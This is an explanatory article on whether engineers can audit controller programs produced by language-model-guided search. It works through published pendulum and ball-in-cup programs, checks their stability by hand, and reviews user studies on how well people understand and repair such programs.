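# Can engineers check control algorithms written by language models?

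## What is generated control code, and what would it mean to audit it?

Generated control code is source code that a large language model writes to control a machine or an industrial process. Large language models are the AI systems behind chatbots, trained on large amounts of text, including program code, to continue whatever text they receive. Since 2024, several research groups have used them to search for controllers, the rules that determine what a pendulum, a legged robot or a steel mill does next. The search returns a short program, usually in Python. Most of these groups say they want a program because an engineer can read it. It is less clear whether reading such a program amounts to checking it, and the answer depends on a few basic ideas from control engineering.

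### The control problem

A household thermostat illustrates the parts of a control system. The room and its heater are the plant, the engineers' word for the machine or process being controlled. The thermometer reading is the state, or as much of the state as the thermostat has access to. Switching the heater on or off is the action. The controller is the rule that determines the action from the reading, here switching the heater on below 19 degrees and off above 21. Course slides from the University of Illinois describe the thermostat's job as holding a reference temperature despite disturbances such as opening doors, changes in the weather or more people in the room.

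The heater warms the room, the warmer room changes the reading, and the reading changes what the heater does. FBSwiki's *Introduction*, on the companion site to Åström and Murray's textbook on feedback, uses the term closed loop for systems that form such a cycle, and lists instability among the drawbacks of feedback. The loop matters to anyone who reads control code because the code describes only the controller, while the behaviour also depends on the heater and the room. With the same rule in a room with a heavy cast-iron radiator, the temperature will climb well past 21 degrees, because the iron stays hot after the heater switches off.

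Bosio and Mueller (2024), in *Synthesizing Interpretable Control Policies through Large Language Model Guided Search*, state the problem in a form that suits programs. Time advances in steps. At step $t$ the plant has a state $x_t$, a list of numbers such as positions and speeds, and the controller chooses an action $u_t$:

$$x_{t+1} = f(x_t, u_t), \qquad u_t = \mathrm{policy}(x_t)$$

Here $f$ is the plant, and "policy" is the machine-learning word for a controller. Each step earns a reward $r_t = g(x_t, u_t)$, and the aim is to find the policy with the largest total over a fixed horizon $T$:

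$$R = \sum_{t=0}^{T} r_t$$

For the thermostat, $g$ might add one point for every comfortable minute and subtract something for fuel. The usual approach fixes the form of the policy in advance, as a linear formula or a neural network, and uses an optimiser to adjust the numbers inside it. Bosio and Mueller search for the program itself. The space of possible programs is infinite and has no gradient for an optimiser to follow, and nearly every random string of symbols in it fails to run. The language model's role is to propose candidates that run and resemble something a programmer might try.

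### The search loop

A person first writes a task file with three parts. The first part describes the task and names the software libraries that the code may use. The second is starter code, which can be trivial. In Bosio and Mueller's template, it returns a random number as its action. The third is the evaluator, a function that runs a candidate in a simulator and adds up the reward. The template's evaluator runs each candidate for 1,000 steps.

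The prompt contains two programs from earlier rounds, labelled as versions 0 and 1, followed by the first line of version 2 and a comment describing it as an improvement. The model fills in the body. Bosio and Mueller used StarCoder2-Instruct, an open model with 15 billion parameters, without further training. They note that training on human-written code biases such models towards concise, readable programs. The reward does not score readability, so the output looks readable in large part because of the model's training data.

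Each new program then runs in closed loop with the simulated plant, inside a sandbox so that a crash cannot stop the search. The search discards programs with syntax errors and stores the promising ones, with their scores, in a database used to build the next prompt. Ten separate populations evolve in parallel. From time to time, the search replaces the programs in the weaker populations with the best programs from the others, which keeps it from settling too early on one idea. A run produced on the order of 10,000 programs and took about ten hours on a single graphics card.

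Later systems vary the feedback they put in the prompt. In *Code Evolution for Control*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2026) compared three versions of the loop on a simulated lunar lander, each with about 45 calls to the model. The version that returned episode statistics and failure modes along with the score reached an average reward of 66.6; the two that returned less reached 9.1 and 6.2. *Multimodal LLM-Assisted Evolutionary Search for Programmatic Control Policies* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2025) adds pictures of the controller's behaviour to the feedback. In *Combining Large Language Models and Gradient-Free Optimization for Automatic Control Policy Synthesis*, Bosio, Guarrera and colleagues (2025) have the model write the structure of the program, and a numerical optimiser then tunes every number in it. On a simulated Unitree A1, a four-legged robot, this raised the reward from 33.8 to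 152.5.

A single turn of the loop can be easy to understand. *Code to Control* (Ahmed, Tenenbaum and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller for the video game Pong that steered the paddle towards the ball's current height and kept arriving late. The model received a record of that play and moved the target to where the ball would be five ticks later, with a tighter tolerance around it. The score rose from −8 to +18 in the next game. Most turns go less well, and 72% of 360 episodes across six Atari games scored below the best controller already found in the same run. Progress therefore depends on keeping the best program, and the evaluator determines which one that is.

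The evaluator measures reward, which can be high even when the controller fails at the task. The humanoid robot in the same study earned a return of 473 but finished the median episode 0.44 metres behind its starting point. The environment gives a bonus for every step on which the robot stays up, and this bonus came to 512 points before deductions, so a controller that hardly moves can still score well.

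Once the search ends, the language model is gone. Bosio and Mueller stress that they use it only in the design phase, and what runs on the plant is ordinary code. Ahmed and colleagues timed their Atari controllers at 11.4 microseconds per action, against 1.29 seconds when a language model picked each action itself. That second arrangement has its own literature: *Evaluating LLMs as Interpretable Controllers for Dynamical Systems* (2026) examines models that sit inside the running loop and give reasons in words as they go. For an auditor the difference is large. A generated controller is a fixed text, and most of the published ones return the same action whenever they receive the same input. (There are exceptions. One of the quadruped controllers that Bosio and colleagues found adds a little random noise to every command.)

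### Controllers as programs before and after language models

In 1992 John Koza proposed genetic programming, a way of searching for programs that represents each one as a tree of operations and breeds better ones by exchanging branches and making random changes. *Minimalist Genetic Programming* (2026) describes the results as "at least potentially" interpretable because they are symbolic. Koza and colleagues were writing about automatically created controllers by 2000, and *Discovering Continuous-Time Memory-Based Symbolic Policies using Genetic Programming* (2024) continues that line of work. Formal requirements were also added to the search before language models were. In *Formal synthesis of closed-form sampled-data controllers for nonlinear continuous-time systems* (2020), genetic programming evolves controllers under a formal specification, with a grammar that every candidate has to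 obey.

Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018), in *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, used a different method to produce readable controllers. They designed a small programming language for policies and, for each task, a "sketch" that limits the form a policy may take. For a simulated racing car, the sketch allowed any number of if-branches, each holding a PID controller. PID controllers, the standard choice in industry, add up three terms, for the present error, the accumulated error and the rate at which the error is changing. They first trained a neural network to drive, then searched for the program in the language whose outputs came closest to the network's. The resulting rule for acceleration used two of the car's 29 sensors. The programs drove less well than the network, though more smoothly, and they transferred more easily to unfamiliar tracks. Off-the-shelf verification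 tools could also check properties of the programs. However, somebody has to design the language and the sketch, and the search cannot find a good controller that the sketch excludes.

Language models removed that restriction. In December 2023, *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, by Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, presented FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system in which a language model makes the program changes that Koza's method made at random. It needed about a million samples from the model to find new constructions in combinatorics and new rules for packing items into bins. None of these are controllers, but Bosio and Mueller applied the same loop to control the following year. The FunSearch team called its programs "more interpretable" than a bare list of the solution's elements, which is a low bar. Bosio and Mueller also argued that programs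 are readable, but in control the comparison is with neural networks.

Bosio and Mueller began with two small tasks, swinging up a pendulum and catching a ball on a string in a cup. In 2025 Hu and colleagues added the lunar lander and a car-racing game in which the program works from images, and Bosio and colleagues went as far as simulated quadrupeds, with every program under 35 lines. The Atari games and hot steel rolling followed in 2026. Siboni, Kiamousavi and colleagues chose steel rolling for *From Language Models to Control Policies* (2026) because plant operators need controllers they can audit. *LEMCA* (2026) applies the same kind of search to systems that switch between modes. Its Python program sets out the modes, the sensors and the conditions for switching in readable code, but the controllers inside it are neural networks, which engineers can't read in the same way.

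### The claim

Bosio and Mueller argue that programming languages are "inherently interpretable" because people use them to instruct machines, so a control engineer or system operator can read the policy, understand it and change it. They set a fairly demanding standard for interpretability in control, which they say should include the ability to modify the system with a clear understanding of the consequences.

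The claim draws its force from a contrast with controllers made by deep reinforcement learning, which trains a neural network by trial and reward. Such a network stores its behaviour in thousands or millions of numerical weights, none of which means anything alone, so an engineer cannot trace a failure to a particular line. In the sharpest version of this comparison, Guo and colleagues write that people can have their best lunar-lander program, which has 59 lines, "reviewed, audited, and certified" in ways that a network with about 10,000 parameters does not permit. The program landed successfully, which means it earned a total reward of at least 200, in 70% of episodes, compared with 60% for the network, but its average reward was lower, at 144 compared with 214.

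Neither study had outside engineers read the code. Guo and colleagues measured interpretability by counting lines of code and the branching paths through them. Bosio and Mueller edited one of their own controllers by hand and improved it, which is some evidence that the code can be understood, but they had built the system themselves. They write that user studies could still help.

### Five things that "interpretable" runs together

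Lipton (2016) complained in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that papers call models interpretable without defining the term, and that the term covers several distinct ideas. For generated controllers, it helps to distinguish five.

Code is readable when an engineer can follow its syntax, names and layout. Readability is a property of the text, and short Python programs usually have it.

A program's behaviour is predictable if a person can work it out from the text. Lipton calls this simulatability, meaning that a person given the inputs can step through every calculation in reasonable time and arrive at the output. A model in any notation can be too large for this, and Lipton held that a long enough rule list or a deep enough decision tree may be less transparent than a compact neural network. He was writing about models that make one prediction at a time. A controller is harder to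 predict because its actions feed back into its inputs. The lunar-lander program, for example, divides the descent into three bands of altitude. Near the ground it fires the main engine if the craft is falling faster than a set speed, and anybody can work out that action for a given state. But a reader can't tell from the thresholds which starting conditions will lead to the 30% of episodes that are unsuccessful. To find out, they would have to trace the whole loop, including the spacecraft's motion, over hundreds of steps, or run the simulator.

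Explaining why control code works means identifying which feature of the plant it exploits, and therefore where it should stop working. Herrmann and Pallez (2025), in *An In-depth Study of LLM Contributions to the Bin Packing Problem*, found FunSearch's packing rules human-readable yet "largely opaque even to domain experts". To understand one of the rules, they had to run experiments on it, much as they would with a black box. Some systems do attach a description in words. In the search of Hu and colleagues, each program comes with a "thought", a short summary of its intended strategy. Showing that the program succeeds because of that strategy requires separate evidence.

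A proof establishes that a program meets its specification, a precise statement of what the program must or must not do, for every input the specification covers. Nobody has to understand the program's strategy to prove this, but the proof guarantees only what the specification states. Siboni and colleagues proved key safety properties for all 174 of their steel-rolling controllers, and the best of them could still stall before finishing the job.

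An audit is a check against stated requirements that leaves evidence another person can inspect. It may use reading, tests, proofs or all of them. An engineer who studies a controller for an afternoon and is satisfied with it may well be right, but colleagues have only the engineer's word for it. A program can also pass a well-documented audit even though nobody can explain how it works. Papers in this literature often use "auditable" and "understandable" together as if one implied the other.

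Bosio and colleagues published the best program from their ball-in-cup search, in which motors move a cup to catch a ball hanging from it on a string. The program is about a dozen lines long and easy to read. It treats the first three numbers of the observation as the ball's position and the rest as the cup's. If the horizontal gap between them exceeds a threshold, it corrects the horizontal command. The next step, labeled in a comment as a fine adjustment of the vertical position, has its own threshold.

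The thresholds are −12.071 and −7.763. The program compares them with absolute values, which are never negative, so both tests always succeed and an engineer could delete them. The names are worse. The task takes place in a plane, where neither object has three coordinates. Bosio and Mueller's earlier paper on the same task lists the eight observed numbers as the cup's two coordinates, the ball's two coordinates and then the four velocities. If that order still holds, the whole program comes down to two lines of arithmetic:

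$$u_x = 5.66\,(x_{\mathrm{cup}} - z_{\mathrm{ball}}), \qquad u_z = 1.023\,(\dot z_{\mathrm{cup}} - x_{\mathrm{ball}}) + 0.531$$

The horizontal command depends on the difference between the cup's sideways position and the ball's height. The "vertical position correction" subtracts the ball's sideways position from the cup's vertical speed. Bosio and colleagues say that the names and comments come from the language model, and that working out what the variables represent would allow further simplification. The controller performs well, averaging 755 points over 1,000 random starts, where a ball in the cup for the entire episode would earn 1,000. A reader who trusts the names will predict the wrong movements. Identifying each variable by its place in the list makes it possible to calculate every command exactly, but does not explain why those commands catch the ball.

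## What can an engineer establish by reading a short controller?

For each of their two tasks, Bosio and Mueller published the best program that their search found. Both programs are short enough to check line by line. The tasks come from the DeepMind Control Suite, a public collection of simulated control problems, so a reader can look up much of what is missing from the code.

### The pendulum program

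The pendulum is a weight on a rod half a metre long, with a motor at the hinge. The motor is too weak to lift the weight directly. The pendulum therefore has to swing back and forth, gaining energy, until it can reach the upright position, where the controller must hold it. At each step the program receives three numbers, $o_0$, $o_1$ and $o_2$, and returns a command $a$ between −1 and 1, a fraction of the motor's full torque. In mathematical notation, the whole program is:

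$$x = \operatorname{arctan2}(-o_1,\, o_0), \qquad a = \begin{cases} 5x - 0.9\,o_2 & \text{if } |x| < 0.5 \\ \operatorname{sign}(o_2) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The function arctan2 recovers an angle from its sine and cosine, so $x$ is the pendulum's angle from upright, in radians. Beyond 0.5 radians (about 29 degrees), the program uses only $o_2$, the angular velocity. It applies full torque in the direction the pendulum is already moving, which adds energy. Engineers call such all-or-nothing commands bang-bang control. Within 0.5 radians, the program switches to a linear formula with one term for the tilt and one that resists motion. This is a PD controller, which is a PID controller without the accumulated-error term.

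An engineer can get this far in a few minutes, and the strategy makes physical sense. Reading the program also reveals a state in which it does nothing. If the pendulum hangs straight down and motionless, $o_2$ is zero, the sign of zero is zero, and the motor gets no command. The simulator would rarely expose this, because each episode starts at a random angle (dm_control's *Pendulum domain*, 2017) and any non-zero velocity triggers full torque. On a real rig, a sensor that rounds small velocities down to zero could leave the pendulum hanging there indefinitely, though one extra line of code would fix this.

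The program's threshold of 0.5 radians may come more from the reward than from the physics. Bosio and Mueller shaped the reward by trial and error. It rises as the pendulum gets closer to upright, falls by a tenth of the torque used, and jumps by one point once the tilt drops below 0.5 radians, the same angle at which the program changes its behaviour.

### A sign that does not match

Bosio and Mueller also give the program as an equation. Near the top, the equation is $u = 5\theta - 0.9\dot\theta$, where $\theta$ is the deviation from upright and $\dot\theta$ is its rate of change. This looks like a direct transcription of the code, with $\theta$ in place of $x$, but whether it is one depends on what the simulator puts into $o_0$ and $o_1$.

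In the source file, the observation begins with the vertical and horizontal components of the pole's direction, which are the cosine and sine of its angle, and the hinge velocity follows. The documentation in EnvPool's *dm control*, for a package that runs the same tasks, lists the orientation and velocity in the same order. The code puts a minus sign in front of the sine, so $x$ is $-\theta$, and the command is

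$$a = -5\theta - 0.9\,\dot\theta.$$

The code pushes a tilted pendulum back towards upright, whereas the printed equation pushes it further over. The source file alone doesn't confirm this, because a separate model file sets the direction of the hinge. If a positive rotation gave a negative sine, $x$ would equal $\theta$ after all, and the program would push the pendulum away from upright. However, Bosio and Mueller's published plots show a swing-up that ends under linear feedback near the top, which such a program could not produce. The most likely explanation is that they dropped a minus sign when they turned the code into mathematics.

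### Is the upright position stable?

Getting the sign right is necessary for balance but does not guarantee it. Bosio and Mueller remark that a local stability analysis "could be trivially carried out" on their equation, but they do not perform one. The analysis they mean, Lyapunov's indirect method, replaces the plant with its straight-line approximation near the balance point and finds the roots of the resulting equation. If every root has a negative real part, small disturbances die out. The calculation below is new.

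They give the pendulum's motion as

$$\ddot\theta - \frac{g}{\ell}\sin\theta + b\,\dot\theta = u,$$

with $g = 9.81$ m/s², $\ell = 0.5$ m and a damping coefficient $b = 0.4$ per second. Gravity pulls the pendulum away from upright with a strength of $g/\ell = 19.62$. The input $u$ has to be an angular acceleration for the units to work, but the program returns a fraction of full torque. Converting one into the other takes a constant, $k$, the angular acceleration that full torque produces. For a weight of mass $m$ and a maximum torque $\tau$, it equals $\tau/(m\ell^2)$. Putting the code's command into the equation, and using $\sin\theta \approx \theta$ for small angles, gives

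$$\ddot\theta = \left(\frac{g}{\ell} - 5k\right)\theta - (b + 0.9k)\,\dot\theta.$$

The last term always slows the pendulum down. Stability therefore depends on the bracket in front of $\theta$, which is negative, as it must be, only if $5k > 19.62$. In terms of torque, $5\tau$ must exceed $mg\ell$, the torque that gravity exerts on a horizontal pendulum. The program contains neither $\tau$ nor $m$, and Bosio and Mueller do not give their values.

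Suppose the weight is 1 kg and full torque is 1 newton-metre. Then $mg\ell$ is 4.905 newton-metres. The gain of 5 exceeds it by about 2%, so the upright position is barely stable.

Another description of the same plant leads to the opposite result. Tassa, Doron and colleagues (2018), in *DeepMind Control Suite*, wrote that the motor is one sixth as strong as it would need to be to lift the weight from horizontal. The later *dm_control* (2020) repeats the figure, and so do Bosio and Mueller. If it were exact, the gain would have to exceed 6, whatever the weight, and a gain of 5 would be too small. The results for four readings of the published material are as follows:

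| Sign of the tilt term | Assumption about full torque | $k$ (per s²) | Roots (per s) | What happens to a small tilt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As printed | 1 N m on a 1 kg weight | 4 | +4.60, −8.60 | doubles about every 0.15 s |
| As in the code | command inserted unconverted | 1 | +3.23, −4.53 | doubles about every 0.2 s |
| As in the code | one sixth of what lifting needs | 3.27 | +0.79, −4.13 | doubles about every 0.9 s |
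| As in the code | 1 N m on a 1 kg weight | 4 | −0.10, −3.90 | halves about every 7 s |

The published swing-up is evidence for the last row. If the motor were one sixth as strong as lifting requires, the pendulum would slip out of the region where the motor can hold it. With a torque of 1 newton-metre and a mass of 1 kg, the ratio is closer to one fifth, and "one sixth" may be a loose description. Tassa and colleagues also wrote that their version of the task gives a reward within 30 degrees of vertical, but the source file sets that bound at 8 degrees. An engineer who takes the plant's properties from the papers rather than the simulator's files could read a program correctly and still reach the wrong conclusion about it.

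A margin of 2% is very thin for a real machine. If the rod were one centimetre longer and the program unchanged, $mg\ell$ would rise to 5.003 and upright would no longer be stable. The pendulum would lean at about 3.5 degrees rather than fall at once, because gravity's pull grows with the sine of the tilt, slightly more slowly than the program's correction, and the two would balance at that angle. With the same program and a rod two centimetres longer, they would not balance anywhere within the motor's limits, and the pendulum would fall.

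The score barely rewarded a larger margin. Holding the pendulum at a tilt of 0.1 radians, with the torque the program would apply there, scores about 1.92 out of a possible 2 points per step. The search also tested every candidate on a pendulum of the same length and weight, so a controller on the edge of stability could score as well as one with a larger margin. The numerical optimiser that Bosio and colleagues later added also searches for the highest score.

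### Catching the pendulum

The roots help explain how the controller works, which is not obvious from the code. Under the assumptions of the last row, the tilt term pulls the pendulum toward upright with a coefficient of $5k = 20$, while gravity pulls it away with 19.62. The two almost cancel near the top, so the controller mostly brakes there. The pendulum loses about 4 radians per second of speed for every radian it travels (the root at −3.90), almost stops near upright, and then creeps the rest of the way over tens of seconds (the root at −0.10). At the sampling time of 15 milliseconds that Bosio and Mueller give, an episode of 1,000 steps ends after 15 seconds, while the pendulum is still creeping.

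This account assumes that the motor can deliver the torque the formula commands. At a standstill, the commanded torque exceeds the motor's maximum once the tilt passes 0.2 radians, and at 0.5 radians it is two and a half times the maximum. The program's description gives the action as between −1 and 1, but no line enforces this, so the simulator or the motor has to limit the command. With 1 newton-metre of torque, the motor cannot hold a stationary pendulum that leans by more than about 12 degrees, although the linear part of the program takes over at 29 degrees.

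The pendulum therefore has to arrive at the right speed. According to the same calculation with the torque limit included, the controller catches a pendulum that crosses the 0.5-radian line at roughly 1.4 to 2.8 radians per second. A slower pendulum falls back and gets another swing, while a faster one goes over the top and down the other side, where the program again pushes in the direction of motion and speeds it up. Bosio and Mueller mention that endless spinning was a common result under their reward, though their plots show an example in which this controller catches the pendulum. Whether this program ever spins endlessly depends on the starting angle and how much energy each swing adds, and an engineer could find out by simulating many starts.

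### The ball-in-cup program

The second task is the same one that the program with the impossible thresholds was solving, but the program examined here came from an earlier search. The string is 0.3 metres long. The program uses the same eight observed numbers to calculate a target position for the cup, and a separate PD controller moves the cup towards it.

The program is a list of ten comparisons, such as whether the fourth number is below −0.2. Each comparison that is true sets the horizontal or vertical target to 1 or −1, sometimes overwriting an earlier value. Bosio and Mueller concede that the program is harder to parse than the pendulum program. They later added the comments that identify each number themselves, to help readers.

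They then simplify the controller by hand. The cup cannot leave a box that extends 0.25 metres from the centre in each direction, so a test for a position above 0.8 is never true, and an engineer can delete it. Three of the ten comparisons can be deleted for similar reasons. Two concern the cup, and the size of the box is enough to rule them out. The third concerns the ball, which can leave the box, so ruling it out also requires the length of the string. The deletion is correct because the ball can get no further than 0.25 + 0.3 = 0.55 metres to the side, but a long enough string would make the branch reachable. Dead code also turns up in the steel-rolling work, where automated tools look for it.

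The seven remaining comparisons amount to this:

$$x_{\mathrm{target}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } x_{\mathrm{cup}} < 0.2 \text{ or } z_{\mathrm{cup}} < 0.2 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

$$z_{\mathrm{target}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } z_{\mathrm{ball}} < -0.2 \text{ or } \dot x_{\mathrm{ball}} > 0.5 \text{ or } \dot z_{\mathrm{ball}} < -0.5 \\ -1 & \text{if } \dot x_{\mathrm{cup}} > 0.2 \text{ or } \dot z_{\mathrm{cup}} < -0.2 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

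Bosio and Mueller's printed formula has $z_{\mathrm{ball}} < 0.2$, whereas the code has $z_{\mathrm{ball}} < -0.2$. The two conditions disagree over a good part of the ball's range. For example, if the ball is at height zero and hardly moving, and the cup above it is drifting to the right at 0.3 metres per second, the code sends the cup down and the formula sends it up. The formula does keep the code's order of precedence, provided that the reader starts at the top and stops at the first line that applies. The conditions overlap, so in any other order the formula would describe a different controller.

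Both formulas derived from the programs contain a sign error, but the code is right in both cases. This doesn't count much against the programs, but it shows that a person's restatement of a program needs checking too. An easy check here is to run each formula and its code on the same few thousand random states and compare the outputs, which would have revealed the disagreement almost immediately.

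The simplified version shows the controller's strategy. The horizontal target is 1 unless the cup is near the top right corner of its box, so the cup spends its time close to the right-hand edge, and Bosio and Mueller conclude that it swings the ball mostly by moving up and down. The formula also shows that the PD controller keeps pushing the cup into the edge, because a target of 1 metre lies far outside a box that ends at 0.25. They do not discuss this, and their reward does not penalise it, since it depends on the position and speed of the ball. On a real machine, a motor could strain against its end stop for most of the episode. Tassa and colleagues warned that it is surprisingly easy to write tasks that "can be solved by very different strategies than expected", and they ran learning agents against each of their tasks to look for such cases. An engineer can see that the cup is pushed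 into the edge by reading the first comparison in this program, but would have to notice it in a simulation if the controller were a neural network.

### Editing by hand

Bosio and Mueller next tried to improve the program. They watched it run and saw that the ball often hit the side of the cup instead of dropping in. They added two lines at the end that reduce the vertical target by 0.1 whenever the ball is more than 0.1 metres above the cup. They intended this to lower the cup slightly so that the ball could fall in.

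They tested the original and edited programs for 10,000 episodes each. The cup started at the centre and the ball at a random position around it, and an episode ended with a catch or after 15 seconds. Both programs used the same random seed, so the starting positions were the same. They report that the edited program caught the ball significantly more often, and show histograms of the catching times. With this many paired episodes, a clear difference is unlikely to be due to luck.

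It is less certain why the edit helps. The new lines act only when the ball is well above the cup. The cup cannot go below −0.25, so the ball must then be above −0.15, and the comparison $z_{\mathrm{ball}} < -0.2$ cannot be true. Only the ball's velocity can then send the cup up, for example when the ball is falling faster than 0.5 metres per second. A ball falling from above the cup may be about to land in it. The original program drives the cup upwards at that moment, towards a target of 1, and the edit changes the target to 0.9. For a cup at height zero, this shortens the distance to the target by a tenth, so the cup still goes up to meet the ball, but a little less hard. The edit reverses the cup's direction only when the target would have been 0 and the cup is slightly below it. A gentler upward push could well reduce collisions with the rim, but the explanation remains a plausible guess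 because the histograms count catches, not collisions.

For the pendulum, an engineer who knows the plant's constants can work out the consequences of an edit on paper, which meets Bosio and Mueller's standard for interpretability. Under the assumptions above, changing the gain from 5 to 6 widens the margin from 2% to 22%, and small tilts die away with a time constant of half a second instead of ten seconds. The calculation works because, near the top, the program is linear and the pendulum is nearly linear. No such calculation is available for the ball and cup, where the string goes slack and the ball bounces off the rim of a moving cup. Reading the code was enough to place the two new lines and work out how they change each command, but establishing that the cup catches more balls required the simulator.

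## How well do people understand such programs when they are tested?

Bosio and Mueller improved a program that their own system had found for a task they had set up themselves. An engineer who inherits a generated controller has neither advantage. Researchers have tested how well people understand programs and simple models made by others, but the participants were rarely engineers.

### What a test can ask

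The simplest test is prediction. The participant gets a policy and a state and works out the next action. Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026), in *ReShap*, set this task for policies that play Atari games, and so did *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025). A policy printed by Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, is a convenient example. It drives a simulated car that is too weak to climb out of a valley directly and has to rock back and forth. From the car's position $p$ and velocity $v$, the program calculates three scores:

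$$\begin{aligned} y_0 &= 0.969\,p - 30.830\,v + 0.575 \\ y_1 &= -0.205\,p + 22.592\,v - 0.63 \\ y_2 &= -0.763\,p + 8.237\,v + 0.054 \end{aligned}$$

The car pushes left if $y_0$ is the largest score, coasts if $y_1$ is, and pushes right if $y_2$ is. Near the bottom of the valley, at $p = -0.5$, a car moving left at 0.03 gets scores of 1.01, −1.21 and 0.19, so it pushes left. A car moving right at the same speed gets −0.83, 0.15 and 0.68, so it pushes right.

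Anybody with a calculator can pass this test, but a reader has to compare several states to notice that the program mostly pushes the car in the direction it is already moving, as the pendulum program did. To know whether the car reaches the top, a reader has to follow the whole loop. A person can even predict actions without knowing what the inputs mean. The decision trees in *ReShap* take 16 numbers that a neural network extracts from the game screen, and a reader could follow every branch correctly without being able to interpret those numbers.

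In a fault-finding test, the participant reviews a program with a known error, either a real one or one the researchers planted. The test also needs correct programs, because otherwise a participant who objects to everything gets a perfect score. In a repair test, the participant changes a poor policy and the researchers measure whether it improves.

Many studies ask people for ratings instead of testing their understanding, since ratings are easier to collect. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) asked 19 AI experts to choose the most interpretable of four kinds of policy for the game Pong. The instructions included the sentence "You do not have to carefully read them", so the answers show which notation looks clearest at a glance. Qian and colleagues asked participants to watch clips of an agent playing and then rate their trust in it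 on a five-point scale. That rating depends on how the agent plays, which people can judge without reading any code.

A rating also can't be checked against a right answer. Even the ball-in-cup program with the misleading variable names would probably be rated highly for clarity.

### Repairing programs in a grid world

In at least one experiment, people have repaired programs that act as policies. Trivedi, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Synthesize Programs as Interpretable and Generalizable Policies*, worked with Karel, a simulated robot that moves around a grid, turns, and picks up or puts down markers. Their system, LEAPS, which uses no language model, trains a neural network on randomly generated programs and then searches the network's internal representation for programs that earn a high reward.

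They recruited three people with programming experience who knew neither the robot's language nor its tasks. Each person had 30 minutes for each of three mediocre programs, including the time to learn the language. The participants first changed up to five statements, then tried again with a limit of three. The rewards, averaged over the three people, were as follows:

| Task | Original program | Up to 3 edits | Up to 5 edits |
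|---|---|---|---|
| TopOff | 0.86 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| FourCorner | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.92 |
| Harvester | 0.47 | 0.85 | 0.89 |

Trivedi and colleagues report an average improvement of 97.1% with three edits and 125% with five. Those figures average the percentage gains for the three tasks, so FourCorner has the most influence on them because its reward started at only 0.25. Averaging the rewards first gives a rise from 0.53 to 0.85 with three edits (61%) and to 0.94 with five (78%), which is still a large gain for half an hour's work. The three-edit result is slightly inflated because the participants had already worked on the same program with five edits.

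The bigger difficulty is that participants did not have to rely on reading the program. The screen showed the robot carrying out the current program and displayed the new reward next to the original one, so a participant could try a change, watch what happened and try another, roughly as an automated search does. Trivedi and colleagues also had no comparison group, such as people who wrote a program from scratch in the same half hour or edited one without seeing the reward.

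One published repair suggests that a participant could fix a program while understanding little of it. Most of the original FourCorner program turns the robot right on the spot, and then the robot puts down one marker. The repaired version, with three edits, keeps these turns and adds nested loops at the end. The loops make the robot walk nine squares, put down a marker and turn, four times over, which raises the reward from 0.25 to 1. The participant understood the task and the language. They may well have recognised the turns as useless, but they could have made the same repair without working out what the turns did.

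Karel is also easier to predict than the pendulum. A command to move takes the robot one square forward and then it stops, so a reader who can follow the program can trace the robot's path on squared paper. The pendulum keeps swinging after the motor cuts out, so a reader of its program needs the equations of motion to work out what a command will do.

### Noticing a model's mistakes

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports the largest experiments on whether simple, visible models help people. The four experiments involved 3,800 members of the public, and the researchers registered their hypotheses in advance. In the basic design, participants saw a New York apartment, guessed what price a model would predict for it, saw the prediction, and then gave their own estimate.

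The model was a linear formula that used either two or eight features of an apartment. Some participants saw its coefficients, such as $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot, while others saw only its output. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues arranged the materials so that all groups saw the same predictions for nearly all the apartments. Differences between the groups therefore came from how the model was presented.

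People who saw the two-feature formula were the best at guessing its predictions, but they followed the model no more closely than people who saw an eight-feature black box. Most participants would have done better if they had accepted the model's predictions.

The last apartments were chosen to test whether people would catch the formula's mistakes. One had three bathrooms, and the formula added $700,000 for the two extra ones even though the apartment had only one bedroom. People who could see the coefficients corrected this overpricing less than people who could not. The second experiment, with prices closer to the national median, gave the same result.

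The effect disappeared in the third experiment, where participants estimated all the prices themselves before they saw the model. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that seeing the coefficients had distracted people from the odd apartment, and that making their own estimates first had drawn their attention to it. They tested this in the fourth experiment by warning some participants about the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Participants who saw no warning were again worse at correcting the model when its coefficients were visible, but there was no significant difference among those who saw the warning.

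People's stated confidence in a model was a poor indicator of how closely they followed its predictions. In the first experiment, people who saw the two-feature formula were more confident in its predictions than those with the eight-feature black box, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but both groups departed from the predictions by the same amount. In the second experiment, the difference in confidence was no longer significant.

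These participants were not engineers, and a price formula has no feedback loop. Engineers may still benefit from seeing the source code. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues designed the trap apartments by reading the coefficients, and they point out that this would have been harder with a black box. They were looking for inputs that would make the formula fail, while the participants had the same coefficients but were asked to price one apartment after another.

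An engineer who audits a controller before installation is in the researchers' position, while a plant operator who watches it run with the code open is closer to the participants. An alarm that reports an unusual state may be more useful to the operator than the code, although nobody has tested that on a plant.

### Software reviewers and an AI label

Recent experiments with professionals have used ordinary software. Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (*Same Scrutiny, More Time*, 2026) asked 32 practitioners from 20 organisations to review four Python files while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. The participants had seven years of industry experience on average, and the files were about 77 lines long, not much longer than the lunar-lander program. Each review lasted up to ten minutes.

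Khojah and colleagues planted faults in code written entirely by people and labelled some passages as the output of a fictional AI tool, with the prompt that had supposedly produced them. Some participants saw a passage with the label and others saw the same passage without it, which separates the effect of the label from the quality of the code.

Participants looked at labelled code longer than unlabelled code, up to 60% longer in the more complex passages. The length of their eye movements hardly changed, which Khojah and colleagues interpret as a sign that they read both equally thoroughly. In interviews, 20 of the 32 said they judged labelled and unlabelled code by the same criteria. Fourteen used the prompt in their review, and some of them treated it as a requirement to check the code against.

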